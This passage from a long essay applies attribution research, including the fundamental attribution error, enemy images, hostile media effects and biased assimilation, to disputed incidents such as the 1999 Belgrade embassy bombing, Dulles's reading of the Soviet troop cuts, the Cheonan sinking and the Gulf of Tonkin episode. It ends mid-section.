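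The US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, called the story "balderdash", according to *NATO bombed a Chinese embassy* (2024), a retrospective in the Columbia Journalism Review. Britain denied it too. These denials are weak evidence that the story was false, because both governments would have denied it either way.

William Arkin, a former US Army intelligence officer, had studied the bombing sites and strongly criticized NATO's campaign in a report for Human Rights Watch. He nevertheless concluded that the Observer was wrong and the bombing was accidental, as Salon (2000) reported. The American media watchdog FAIR objected that Arkin had interviewed only American officers about a story in which European officials accused the Americans.

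Steven Lee Myers of the *New York Times* then investigated, using 30 interviews and leaked documents. He found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate, but he found more mistakes than officials had admitted. When he asked Tenet for comment, Tenet publicly disciplined seven CIA employees, firing one. Myers told CJR in 2024 that no other journalist had been able to match the Observer's claims. The Observer's reporters still stood by them in 2019.

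People still disagree about what the embassy was doing. China's ambassador denied that it had relayed signals for the Yugoslav army. An American official told Myers that it was China's main site for collecting intelligence in Europe, but said the United States had learned this only after the bombing. Either activity, if it took place, would give the Americans a motive but would not prove that they acted on it. Pickering had argued that they had no motive, because they needed China's support at the Security Council to end the war.

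The two accounts contradict each other most directly on the no-hit list. The Observer's flight controller said the list showed the embassy in the right place, while American officials say it had the old address. If a reliable copy from before the strike had the new address, one of the main parts of the official account would be wrong. If it had the old one, the Observer's story would be much harder to believe.

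On the evidence so far, an accident is considerably more likely. The official account is detailed and humiliating for the agency that gave it, and a reporter with leaked documents and no reason to protect the CIA found the same sort of mistakes. The Observer's account depends on anonymous sources whose claims nobody else has corroborated. But the students Zhao surveyed in 1999 had to decide before Myers had published anything, when the main source for the accident explanation was the government that had dropped the bombs.

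### Judging people by what they do

American officials attributed the bombing to circumstances such as a neglected list, an unsuitable method and a missed phone call, while most people in China attributed it to what the Americans wanted. Social psychologists had been studying these two kinds of explanation since the 1960s.

In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), the American psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's rule in Cuba and estimate its writer's true opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Students who believed the writer had chosen which side to argue gave average estimates of about 60 for the pro-Castro essay and 17 for the anti-Castro essay. Other students knew that an instructor had assigned the side. Although an assigned essay is weak evidence of its writer's opinion, their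 estimates still averaged about 44 and 23, a gap roughly half as large.

In *The Intuitive Psychologist and His Shortcomings* (1977), Lee Ross named this neglect of circumstances the fundamental attribution error, the term Payne later applied to his AI models. In an experiment Ross and his colleagues published that year, students drew roles at random for a quiz. The questioners wrote hard questions on subjects they knew, and the contestants failed to answer many of them. Observers then rated the questioners as more knowledgeable in general, although they knew the questioners had chosen the topics.

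The students' faith in American technology resembles the mistake people made in the quiz. The questioner showed only what he knew, and the air campaign showed what the US military did best. Observers saw bombs hit the buildings they were aimed at night after night, but they did not see the military's poorly kept databases. Someone who treats competence as a fixed trait will expect every office to be competent. But neither experiment tested whether people mistake accidents for deliberate acts. The essay writers all meant to write their essays, and readers misjudged only what the essays revealed.

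Thomas Pettigrew extended the idea to groups in *The Ultimate Attribution Error* (1979). He proposed that prejudiced people blame another group's bad acts on its character and explain away its good acts as luck, unusual effort, pressure of circumstances or the work of an exceptional individual. If so, people judge rivals less fairly than they judge strangers, and a rival's good behaviour does little to correct the judgment.

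Gerald Sande and colleagues tested something similar with the Cold War superpowers in *Value-Guided Attributions* (1989). They asked American students to explain acts attributed to either the United States or the Soviet Union, changing only the country named. The students credited their own country with better motives for the same acts. This is close to attribution asymmetry, which is explaining an adversary's harmful acts by its character or aims and one's own side's harmful acts by circumstances. The students could have defended their answers, however, because a country's record is relevant to its motives and they thought the Soviet record was worse.

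### How general is the asymmetry?

Textbooks long taught that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. The CIA's chapter on analysts' errors makes the same assumption. Bertram Malle combined 173 studies in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006) and found an average difference close to zero. The asymmetry did appear for negative events, but it reversed for positive ones. People were more likely to blame circumstances for their own failures and to take personal credit for their successes.

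So the general rule is wrong, or at least much too broad, but the exception for negative events covers cases like the embassy bombing, which was bad for everyone involved. Malle's result also does not undermine the Castro experiment, because Jones and Harris never compared how people explain their own acts with how they explain other people's. But Malle's studies mostly concerned individuals, and a citizen explaining what an air force did is not explaining his own behaviour. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the exception also applies to states at war.

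For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 people in 204 villages in the mainly Pashtun part of Afghanistan, where both the Taliban and the NATO-led force had harmed civilians. Asking villagers directly which side they supported would have been dangerous and unreliable, so the researchers asked whether they approved of policy reforms, and told some of them that the Taliban or the NATO-led force had endorsed the reform. They took the resulting change in approval as a measure of support for that side.

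Villagers who reported harm by the foreign force supported it less and supported the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not produce a matching rise in support for the foreign force. We would expect this if people excuse their own side and blame outsiders for similar harm. But the survey measured support, not how villagers explained the harm, so it cannot show that they saw NATO's mistakes as deliberate. The researchers also could not randomly assign who suffered harm. Some villagers may have thought that a foreign army had less right to be there, so an accidental death would reduce its support more even if everyone agreed that it was accidental.

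In parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested a common remedy for such misjudgments, which is to ask people to take the other side's perspective. They found that both publics were prone to regard their own side's measures as defensive and the other's as threatening. Taking the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had hoped and could backfire when people felt that the rival threatened their identity or goals. Someone who imagines being in a rival's position may see more clearly why the rival would want to harm them.

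One of the students Zhao interviewed in 1999 was pro-American, had stayed away from the demonstrations and believed that there had been ethnic cleansing in Yugoslavia. He tried to think about the bombing "from the perspective of the Americans" and wondered whether the embassy had done something against their interests, but he did not consider that they might have got the address wrong.

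## John Foster Dulles and the Soviet Union: how enemy images resist evidence

John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, became political scientists' standard example of an official whose opinion of a rival hardly improved even when the rival's behaviour did. The Chinese public had to judge American intentions from one bombing and a few weeks of explanations. Dulles dealt with the Soviet Union for years and saw far more of its behaviour, including friendly acts.

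The best-known study of Dulles is *The belief system and national images* by the political scientist Ole Holsti (1962). Holsti starts from the idea that decision-makers act on their image of a situation rather than on the situation itself, and that this image depends on their whole view of the world. An enemy image is a settled picture of another group or state as hostile, which shapes how people interpret new information about it.

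Holsti coded Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union separately for how hostile he considered its policy, how strong and successful he thought it was, and whether he judged it good or bad overall. Dulles's views on hostility, strength and success changed over time. When he saw less hostility, he also tended to see more weakness and failure. But his overall judgment stayed about equally bad. If he had taken friendlier behaviour as a sign of friendlier aims, that judgment should have improved as the hostility fell. He seems instead to have concluded that the Soviets were behaving better because they had no choice.

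Dulles's public statements are imperfect evidence of what he believed. He had to hold allies together and persuade Congress, so he may have had good reason to sound sterner than he felt. His private remarks about the Soviet troop cuts of 1955 and 1956 are better evidence.

### Explaining away a smaller army

In the mid-1950s the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and Western governments most feared the huge Soviet army. They often cited its size as a sign of aggressive aims. In August 1955 the Soviet government announced that it would cut 640,000 troops, and in May 1956 it announced a further cut of 1.2 million, without asking for anything in return.

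Andrew Bowen's *Getting Your Message Across* (2021) uses American archives to trace how officials interpreted these cuts. In November 1955, Dulles told the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, that military spending was too great a burden for the Soviets and that they might reduce it even without a disarmament agreement. On 10 May 1956, he told the council that the Soviets needed more workers in industry and especially in agriculture. He also thought any cut would be aimed at West Germany, where it would strengthen neutralists and pacifists and undermine Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plans to rearm. Dulles explained the cut before he knew its details, which the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent to President Eisenhower four days later.

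A year later Dulles told American ambassadors in Paris that troop numbers were "the most meaningless thing to talk about", because a country could discharge millions of trained men and call them back whenever it had weapons for them. American intelligence estimates predicted that Soviet forces would become more effective as they adapted to nuclear war. So officials who had treated a large Soviet army as a threat could treat a smaller one the same way.

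These private remarks match the pattern Holsti found in Dulles's public statements, so the pattern was probably not just rhetoric. They also show that Dulles read very different events as signs of Soviet weakness. He saw weakness in the Soviet position at the Geneva talks of 1955, which produced no agreement, and again in the troop cuts. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in the autumn of 1956, he took the need for such force as a sign that communism was declining.

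### A belief that nothing can contradict

In the extreme form of this thinking, which political scientists call the inherent bad faith model, people treat even an enemy's friendly acts as evidence of hostility or weakness. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman, whom Nonzero's *Ode to a world-saving idea* quotes, explained that people see hostile acts as confirming their image of the enemy but attribute conciliatory ones to outside pressure or "temporary adjustments to a position of weakness", so the image does not change. His account resembles Pettigrew's of prejudiced groups.

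An official might apply this reasoning to a rival's army. If the army grows, he concludes that the rival is preparing for war. If it shrinks, he concludes that the rival is short of money or wants others to lower their guard. If it stays the same size, he concludes that the rival is waiting for a better moment. Each conclusion could be reasonable and true, but together they mean that no decision about the army's size could show him that the rival is peaceful.

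Arithmetic shows why this cannot be right. Suppose the official thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival is hostile and a 50% chance that it will cut its army this year. If a cut would raise his estimate of hostility to 85%, because he would see it as a trick, then the absence of a cut must lower it to 75%, since the two possible estimates have to average out to his current one. If he would go up to 85% either way, he should be at 85% already, and he would learn nothing from the rival's decision.

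Dulles usually explained the cuts more mildly, as a sign of weakness rather than further proof of hostility. But an official who accepts that explanation and leaves his estimate of Soviet hostility unchanged is assuming that a peaceful Soviet Union would have been no more likely to cut its army than a hostile one. If a hostile but overstretched government would make such a cut 30% of the time and a peaceful one 60% of the time, an official who began 80% confident that the Soviets were hostile should come down to about 67%.

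The model can protect policies as well as beliefs from contrary evidence. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* examines his public statements on the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death in 1953, on Soviet disarmament efforts and on brinkmanship (taking a confrontation to the edge of war). It finds that he took credit for good outcomes but not blame for bad ones, much as Jervis's Hypothesis 11 would predict. Someone who reasons this way will take Soviet concessions as proof that firmness works and Soviet aggression as proof that the Soviets are dangerous and firmness is needed, so he has little reason to ask whether a softer policy would have done better.

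### When the enemy apologizes

Suppose the neighbour's foreign minister telephones the blacked-out capital to apologise, and says his country's spies tripped the safety shutdown by mistake. Ministers who hold the inherent bad faith model can take the apology as a cover story. If it came within the hour, they can conclude that it was prepared in advance, and if it came after a week, that the neighbour admitted only what it could no longer hide. They can see an offer to pay for the damage as an admission of guilt, and the lack of an offer as contempt.

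The ministers have reason to doubt the apology. A government that had blacked out the capital on purpose might well say the same thing, so the apology alone is weak evidence. But they make a mistake if they ignore Jervis's advice to decide what would change their minds. They might, for instance, ask the neighbour to hand over the spies' instructions and the records of what they did that night, and to show the engineers where the rest of its code is. A guilty neighbour could forge some of this, but that would be harder than apologising by telephone.

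Bowen's main argument is that officials believe a rival's reassurances when its leaders have risked their own political position at home to give them, usually by going against powerful groups such as the army. He tested this on nine cases of Soviet reassurance and did not study apologies. If it also holds for apologies, a neighbour that publicly dismissed its spy chief would be more convincing than one that sent a polite note. But even that might not be enough. The American account of the Belgrade bombing humiliated the CIA, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected it partly because it found the errors too embarrassing to be credible.

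### How much of the image was accurate?

Dulles was partly right about the troop cuts. In September 1955, after visiting Moscow, Adenauer wrote to Eisenhower that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had complained of having to spend so much on arms. Khrushchev did want the money and the workers for the civilian economy. He also hoped that a smaller army would draw Western Europeans into negotiations and so force the Americans to join in, which is close to what Dulles suspected. Americans also had good reason to doubt the numbers, because the Soviet government kept the size of its forces secret. According to Soviet documents declassified later, the forces' authorized strength in 1955 was 4.8 million, almost a million less than the figure Khrushchev gave in 1960.

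The same documents indicate that the reductions were real. Soviet forces fell from 5.4 million around the time of Stalin's death to 4.4 million by January 1956. According to Bowen, the labour shortage was not severe enough to force the cuts, and Khrushchev could have dealt with it in ways that carried less political risk. Bowen concludes that Khrushchev sincerely wanted to reassure the West and that the Americans misjudged him. That is probably right about the cuts, but it doesn't mean that Soviet intentions were benign in general, since the same leaders invaded Hungary and made nuclear threats during the Suez crisis later in 1956. An official could have been right to distrust them and still have given too little weight to the troop cuts.

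Another objection is that the Americans may have turned the Soviets down for reasons unrelated to misperception. By May 1955, the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty. Matthew Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990) uses declassified American documents to argue that the United States did not want one. In game theory terms, the two governments were in Deadlock, where at least one side prefers no agreement, rather than a Prisoners' Dilemma, where both would gain from cooperating but each fears that the other will cheat. If so, correcting Dulles's image of the Soviets might have changed little. Calling a Soviet offer a trick is also a convenient way to refuse it, so a refusal on those grounds is weak evidence of what American officials believed.

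Organizations can also benefit from an enemy image. In his lecture notes *What Were They Thinking?*, Stephen Van Evera suggests that armed forces sometimes exaggerate other countries' hostility because they have to justify the money and recruits they ask for. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, fits this description. In January 1956 he said the Soviets had "no intention whatever of keeping any agreement" if they could get out of it to their advantage. But Van Evera notes that American military leaders were much more cautious about war than civilian policymakers between about 1980 and 2003, so an official's employer is not a reliable guide to his views.

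### What it took to change their minds

Eisenhower had much the same information as Dulles and Radford but was more open to the possibility that the Soviets had changed. He dismissed the 1956 troop cut as an imitation of his own "New Look" strategy, which relied more on nuclear weapons and less on troops. This was a fair guess, because Khrushchev also thought that nuclear weapons had made large armies less important. But Eisenhower had said that accepting aerial inspection would count in the Soviets' favour, and they refused it. He arguably set the bar too high, but his view did not fit the inherent bad faith model, because it allowed for evidence that could change it.

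Even Dulles's image of the Soviet Union was not completely closed to evidence, according to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56* (2014). For three years after Stalin's death, most American policymakers rejected the signs of change because they were convinced that his successors were Stalinists too. This conviction began to give way after the Soviet Communist Party's congress of February 1956, where Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a secret speech. By the end of the year, Ullrich argues, neither Eisenhower nor Dulles still thought of the Soviet leaders as Stalinists.

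The speech may have been more persuasive than the troop cuts because it was harder to explain as a show for foreigners. Khrushchev gave it behind closed doors and at serious risk to his position. But it did not make Dulles trust him. In June 1956 Dulles told the National Security Council that Khrushchev was the most dangerous Soviet leader since the revolution, because he was emotional and could act without calculating the consequences. He also said that people generally recognized the Kremlin's leaders as evil men, though he wanted to try to induce those leaders to "shed their wicked ways". This is consistent with Holsti's finding if Dulles stopped seeing the Soviet leaders as copies of Stalin but still condemned them and their system.

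In January 1960 Khrushchev announced another cut of 1.2 million troops, including 250,000 officers, and this time American officials accepted it as a sign of defensive aims. Bowen argues that they did so because the cut was too large and too public to dispute and plainly threatened the Soviet military's interests. They still worried about Soviet missiles. Dulles had died the year before, so we cannot know from this episode whether he would have changed his mind.

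### The same picture from the other side

In 1960 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, travelled around the Soviet Union talking to ordinary people. He reported the following year that they saw the United States much as Americans saw the Soviet Union. Each side thought the other was an untrustworthy aggressor whose government deceived its own people. Psychologists call such matching views mirror images.

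Bronfenbrenner also described how American schoolchildren explained photographs of Soviet roads lined with young trees. Some suggested that the trees were there to stop people from seeing beyond the road, or that planting them made work for prisoners. When asked about trees along American roads, the children said they gave shade and kept down the dust. This comparison was less careful than the later experiment in which Sande and colleagues changed only the country named, but it is striking because planting a tree is so harmless.

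When two countries each call the other the aggressor, one of them may be right. Even then, Jervis argued, each side is likely to underestimate how frightening it looks. Khrushchev later recalled discovering at the Geneva summit of 1955 that "our likely enemies feared us as much as we feared them". He hoped that a smaller army would remove some of that fear. Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower in May 1956 that the troop cut showed better than any words that the Soviet Union sincerely wanted peace. Eisenhower replied in August that he doubted such cuts would do much to eliminate fear.

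## Contested evidence: news of the 1982 Beirut massacre and the sinking of the Cheonan

Governments often try to settle an argument about blame by publishing more evidence. Pickering tried this in Beijing in 1999 and persuaded few people. South Korea tried it on a larger scale in 2010, after its warship the Cheonan broke in two and sank near North Korea. Investigators from five countries concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship, and displayed parts of the torpedo. A year later, about a quarter of people in Seoul still did not trust the finding. Psychologists had been studying for three decades how people who disagree respond to the same evidence, and their experiments help explain this distrust.

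### One broadcast, two complaints

In September 1982, after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred Palestinian civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. The killings were deliberate, but people disagreed about how much responsibility Israel bore. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. Before watching, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel an average of 22% of the responsibility, and the pro-Arab students 57%.

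Afterwards the students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7. Each group also thought the editors personally sympathized with the other side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, the tendency of opposed partisans to see the same coverage as slanted against their own side.

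Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. First, people judge the same content differently. A report that gives each side equal weight will seem unfair both to someone who thinks nearly all the facts favour Israel and to someone who thinks nearly all of them are against it. Second, people perceive or remember different content. After watching the same tape, the pro-Arab students recalled that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while the pro-Israeli students recalled 16% and 57%. Both mechanisms seem to have contributed, because the groups still disagreed about fairness after a statistical adjustment for what they thought the programmes contained. But the experiment could not show whether the students had noticed different things or had noticed the same things and remembered them differently.

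The neutral students' average was 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli view. Vallone and colleagues warned against concluding from this that the pro-Israeli students were right. They noted that Americans who called themselves neutral may have leaned towards Israel without realizing it, and that the better-informed neutrals gave ratings about midway between the two sides.

In both partisan groups, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. They may have known more facts that the programmes left out. But they also cared more about the conflict, and knowledge and concern were too closely related for the study to separate their effects.

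The effect does not appear every time people take sides. After the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular newspaper and magazine articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few participants felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over. An unexplained disaster during a crisis is more like the Beirut case, because people are still frightened and angry when the first reports appear.

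A 2011 meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim combined 34 studies and found a moderate average correlation of .296 (95% confidence interval .223 to .367). In a 2020 master's thesis, *The Hostile Media Effect*, Krismer criticized its statistical methods and its mixing of experiments with surveys that didn't control what people had watched. Krismer's own meta-analysis included only studies that showed both sides the same material. It found an average gap between opposed groups of 0.67 standard deviations (0.42 to 0.93), based on 46 results from 23 studies. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that the average partisan rates a report as more hostile to their own side than about three-quarters of their opponents do. Hansen and Kim's correlation converts to a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations, so the criticisms make little difference to the size of the effect. Some of the studies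 used slanted news, and both sides could then agree on the direction of the slant but disagree about its strength.

### Does mixed evidence drive people apart?

The Beirut result looks odd next to an earlier experiment by two of the same psychologists, in which people found support for their own views in evidence that favoured neither side. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two studies the researchers had made up, one showing that the death penalty deterred murder and the other showing that it did not. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result.

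On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated how well each study had been carried out, giving the one that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes. It can also explain the complaints about the Beirut coverage. People who have judged evidence this way for years will think that most of the good evidence is on their side, so a balanced programme will seem to misrepresent it.

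As Jervis argued about governments, people with good grounds for a belief can reasonably be wary of evidence against it. Vallone and colleagues say the students counted the studies' obvious weaknesses only against the result they disliked, which is harder to defend.

After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they favoured it more, by an average of 1.5 points, and opponents said they favoured it less, by 1.7. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence makes opposing groups more extreme. Later researchers have mostly replicated the biased ratings but have questioned this conclusion. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarization when people reported changes in their own attitudes. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that real shifts from a moderate to an extreme position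 occur but are infrequent.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that the original study had no control group, because Lord and colleagues gave every student the same mixed evidence. They also criticize it for asking students to estimate how much their own minds had changed, since people may answer that question by saying how strongly they feel. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the evidence has found polarization.

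Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people online and got the same pattern, including the self-reported polarization. But they also randomly assigned other participants to read different combinations of studies. Comparing these groups showed that people moved towards the evidence, even when it contradicted their views. Each study that found a deterrent effect raised liberals' belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered conservatives' belief by about 0.5. Participants' support for the death penalty itself changed less.

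In a draft of a book on persuasion, Coppock describes a similar experiment with an opinion article in favour of a flat tax. Support for the tax rose among both Democrats and Republicans who read it, by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. The gap between the two parties stayed about the same.

New evidence about an accident will probably move everyone a little in the same direction, leaving them as far apart as they were. It is less likely to make most people cling harder to their first opinion.

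### The torpedo under the Cheonan

The South Korean corvette Cheonan, a small warship, sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea on the evening of 26 March 2010, and 46 sailors died. The South Korean government set up a Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group of 74 people, including 24 experts from the United States, Australia, Britain and Sweden. On 20 May the group published a short statement, *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS "Cheonan"* (2010), which concluded that a North Korean submarine had torpedoed the ship and that "there is no other plausible explanation." North Korea denied any involvement and offered to send its own inspectors.

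The main rival explanations were accidents. Some doubters thought the ship had run aground, and others that it had hit one of South Korea's own mines. The investigators' evidence is stronger against grounding than against a mine. They reported that the keel had bent sharply upwards and that a sentry on a nearby island saw a white flash about 100 metres high. Eleven stations also detected two pulses of very low-frequency sound 1.1 seconds apart, which the investigators attributed to an underwater explosion and the gas bubble it created. Running aground should not produce such pulses, but a mine exploding beneath the hull might, so these findings do little to distinguish a mine from a torpedo.

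The May statement's case against a mine depends mainly on parts that a dredging ship recovered on 15 May, including propellers, a motor and a steering section. The investigators said the parts matched drawings in a brochure that North Korea used to sell its CHT-02D torpedo abroad. One part had a Korean mark inside that looked handwritten and meant "No. 1", similar to a mark on a North Korean torpedo that South Korea already had.

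The group also said that a few small North Korean submarines had left port two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it. This fits an attack, but it is good evidence of one only if such submarines seldom went to sea. The statement did not include how often they did.

### The scientists' objections

Two professors in the United States, Lee and Suh, argued in *Rush to Judgment* that inconsistencies in the report called its conclusion into question, and that the government should restart the investigation with a new team. The investigators replied in *Response to "Rush to Judgment"*. According to the investigators' summary, Lee and Suh claimed that neither the hull nor the sailors' bodies showed signs of an explosion outside the ship, and that nobody could establish a causal link between the torpedo and the sinking.

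The two sides interpreted some of the same facts in opposite ways. Medical examiners found fractures and cuts on the dead but no burns or fragments. The investigators considered this consistent with an explosion in the water some distance from the hull, which would break the ship with a shock wave and a bubble rather than with fire and metal. They also described 25 of their members as coming from ten leading Korean expert agencies, while *Rush to Judgment* described the same 25 as coming from ten "military-related research institutes". Both descriptions could be accurate, but the first would probably make a reader trust the investigators more.

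The objection about a causal link is reasonable, because the parts could already have been on the seabed. But it would be quite a coincidence for a South Korean warship to break in two, for some other reason, where the remains of a North Korean torpedo lay. Anyone who finds that too unlikely and still rejects the official finding has to believe that somebody planted or misidentified the parts. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the two professors did accuse the South Korean government of fabricating evidence, and that the investigators released new details in July to answer them.

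The published evidence suggests that a North Korean torpedo most likely sank the Cheonan. A torpedo would explain both the signs of an explosion and the torpedo parts that were recovered, and the investigators included foreign specialists who would have been hard to draw into a fraud. But the evidence will seem weaker to readers who distrust the people who collected it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much trust in the Defence Ministry can matter. Before the dredging ship finds anything, two South Koreans both think there is a 30% chance that North Korea attacked the Cheonan. Both also think torpedo parts like those the ship later finds would turn up after half of all attacks. One trusts the ministry and puts the chance of the parts turning up after an accident at 1%. The other thinks the ministry might well plant them and puts it at 20%. The discovery multiplies the first person's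 odds of an attack by 50 and the second person's by 2.5, so the first is now about 96% sure of an attack and the second about 52%. Both have become more confident of an attack and neither has made an arithmetic error, but they now disagree sharply despite starting with the same estimate.

If the ministry then publishes a chemical analysis of the same parts, the second person has little reason to shift their view further, because officials who would plant a torpedo would also falsify a laboratory report. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) makes the stronger claim that even people who move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence may be evaluating it without bias. Coppock gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who watches film of a Moon rocket taking off and becomes more convinced that NASA faked the landings, because NASA would broadcast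 such film if it were lying. His reasoning can be consistent even though it starts from a false assumption about NASA.

### Who doubted the finding?

South Korea was to hold local elections on 2 June, two weeks after the statement. The Los Angeles Times article *In South Korea, competing reactions to sinking of warship* (2010) reported that some critics claimed President Lee Myung-bak, a conservative, had timed the statement to help his party. Rhyu Si-min, an opposition candidate for governor of the province around Seoul, had dismissed the torpedo and mine theories as conjecture. On 18 May he said the government needed to show that an explosion outside the ship had sunk it and that a North Korean torpedo or mine had caused the explosion (Daily NK, *South Korea Splits along Political Lines*). Two days later the investigators claimed to have shown both.

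The civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy had also asked for proof in stages, first that a torpedo caused the explosion and then that North Korea was responsible. After the statement, the group said many questions remained. People can specify in advance what evidence they need, as Jervis recommends, and still disagree about whether they have received it.

Most South Koreans accepted the finding from the start. A Korea Research poll in May 2010 found that 72% thought North Korea was responsible. By March 2011, the investigators had answered their critics and the ministry had issued a much longer final report. That month, Daily NK, a Seoul news site critical of North Korea, surveyed 500 residents of the city and reported in *3 in 10 Don't Trust Cheonan Result* that 73.6% trusted the finding and 26.4% did not. The polls asked different questions of different people, so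 the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that the extra evidence won over many doubters.

Belief that North Korea sank the Cheonan did rise for a while in between, for a reason unrelated to the hull or the torpedo. In November 2010 North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed civilians. A month later, according to Daily NK, 83.6% of respondents in another poll blamed North Korea for the Cheonan. *South Korea still divided over deadly warship sinking*, in the Star-Advertiser, cites a government-commissioned survey with a similar figure of eight in ten. The shelling was relevant because it showed that North Korea was willing to kill South Koreans openly, but it was just as relevant in March as in December. If the fall by March was real, part of the earlier rise probably came from anger rather than from a lasting change in how people judged the evidence.

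Among the doubters in Daily NK's survey, 46.2% said the scientific evidence was insufficient, and publishing more of it could in principle satisfy them. Another 20.5% thought the investigators might have manipulated the evidence, and 10.6% said the investigating group's membership was biased. A longer report from the same investigators would do little to persuade these respondents. Only 18.2% said the ship had probably run aground or hit a South Korean mine. Most doubters seem to have been more certain that the government was unreliable than about what had happened to the ship.

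The survey results were broken down by age rather than by party or ideology. Distrust was highest among people in their thirties, at 34.7%, and fell to 7.6% among those in their fifties and 6.0% among those in their sixties. Politics may explain some of this gap, since older South Koreans tend to be more conservative, but they also grew up closer to the Korean War. Jeong Eun-mi of Seoul National University wrote in a Korean-language study of attitudes to reunification that the sinking deepened the conflict between progressives and conservatives. But opinion did not simply follow party lines. The opposition won the June elections when roughly seven in ten South Koreans blamed North Korea, so unless voters differed greatly from the people polled, many must have believed the government's account and still voted for the opposition.

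Liberals and conservatives both reason like this. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined experiments on whether people judge information more favourably when it suits their politics. The average correlation was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, which is no real difference. People in different countries disagreed in the same way. *22% of Chinese believe S. Korea responsible for Cheonan sinking* (Kang, 2010) reported a small survey by a South Korean lawmaker's staff, in which Chinese respondents blamed South Korea and the United States more than North Korea.

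After the Belgrade bombing, people who distrusted the American government rejected its claim that the bombing was an accident and believed it was deliberate. South Koreans who distrusted their own government rejected its claim that the Cheonan had been attacked, and many of them favored an accident as the explanation. Distrust can therefore lead people to either explanation, depending on which one the government offers.

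Even a theory that the Cheonan sank by accident could involve a plot. According to *More than 350K have visited wreckage of South Korean warship*, some people claimed that the South Korean government had arranged the attack itself to win support for its policy towards the North. In *Fortune-teller and Cheonan* (2010), the columnist Michael Breen described a sceptical friend's milder theory that an American ship had torpedoed the Cheonan by mistake during a joint exercise. This theory still required officials in Seoul to have knowingly blamed North Korea for an accident it had not caused.

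## The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964: judgment under time pressure

South Korea's investigators took eight weeks to announce who had sunk the Cheonan. On 4 August 1964, the US government took less than a day to conclude that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin and send planes to bomb North Vietnam in return. Many historians now believe there was no attack that night. The destroyers had fired at false radar contacts, and American intelligence staff mistook North Vietnamese radio messages for proof of a battle. Within days Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave President Lyndon Johnson a legal justification for widening the Vietnam War.

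*Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, by Robert Hanyok, gives the fullest account of the intelligence. Hanyok was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. The agency kept his study secret until 2005.

### The real attack, two days earlier

On the night of 30 July, South Vietnamese commandos raided the North Vietnamese island of Hon Me as part of a covert programme that Americans had planned and equipped. The American destroyer Maddox was collecting intelligence along the same coast. The two operations had separate commanders, but the North Vietnamese seem to have connected them. On the afternoon of 2 August, three of their torpedo boats chased the Maddox, which fired warning shots and then fought them off with help from carrier aircraft. The aircraft damaged the boats, and the Maddox was left with a single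 bullet hole.

Johnson did not retaliate. American listening posts had picked up contradictory orders to the boats, including one from naval headquarters in Haiphong not to fight by day. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later wrote that officials thought the attack might have been "a miscalculation or an impulsive act of a local commander". Officials could therefore consider a situational explanation even for a real enemy attack.

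But Johnson also made it harder to hold back a second time. He warned North Vietnam of "grave consequences" if it attacked again, and sent the Maddox back to the coast with another destroyer, the Turner Joy. On the night of 3 August, the commandos shelled a North Vietnamese radar station.

### A battle on the radar screen

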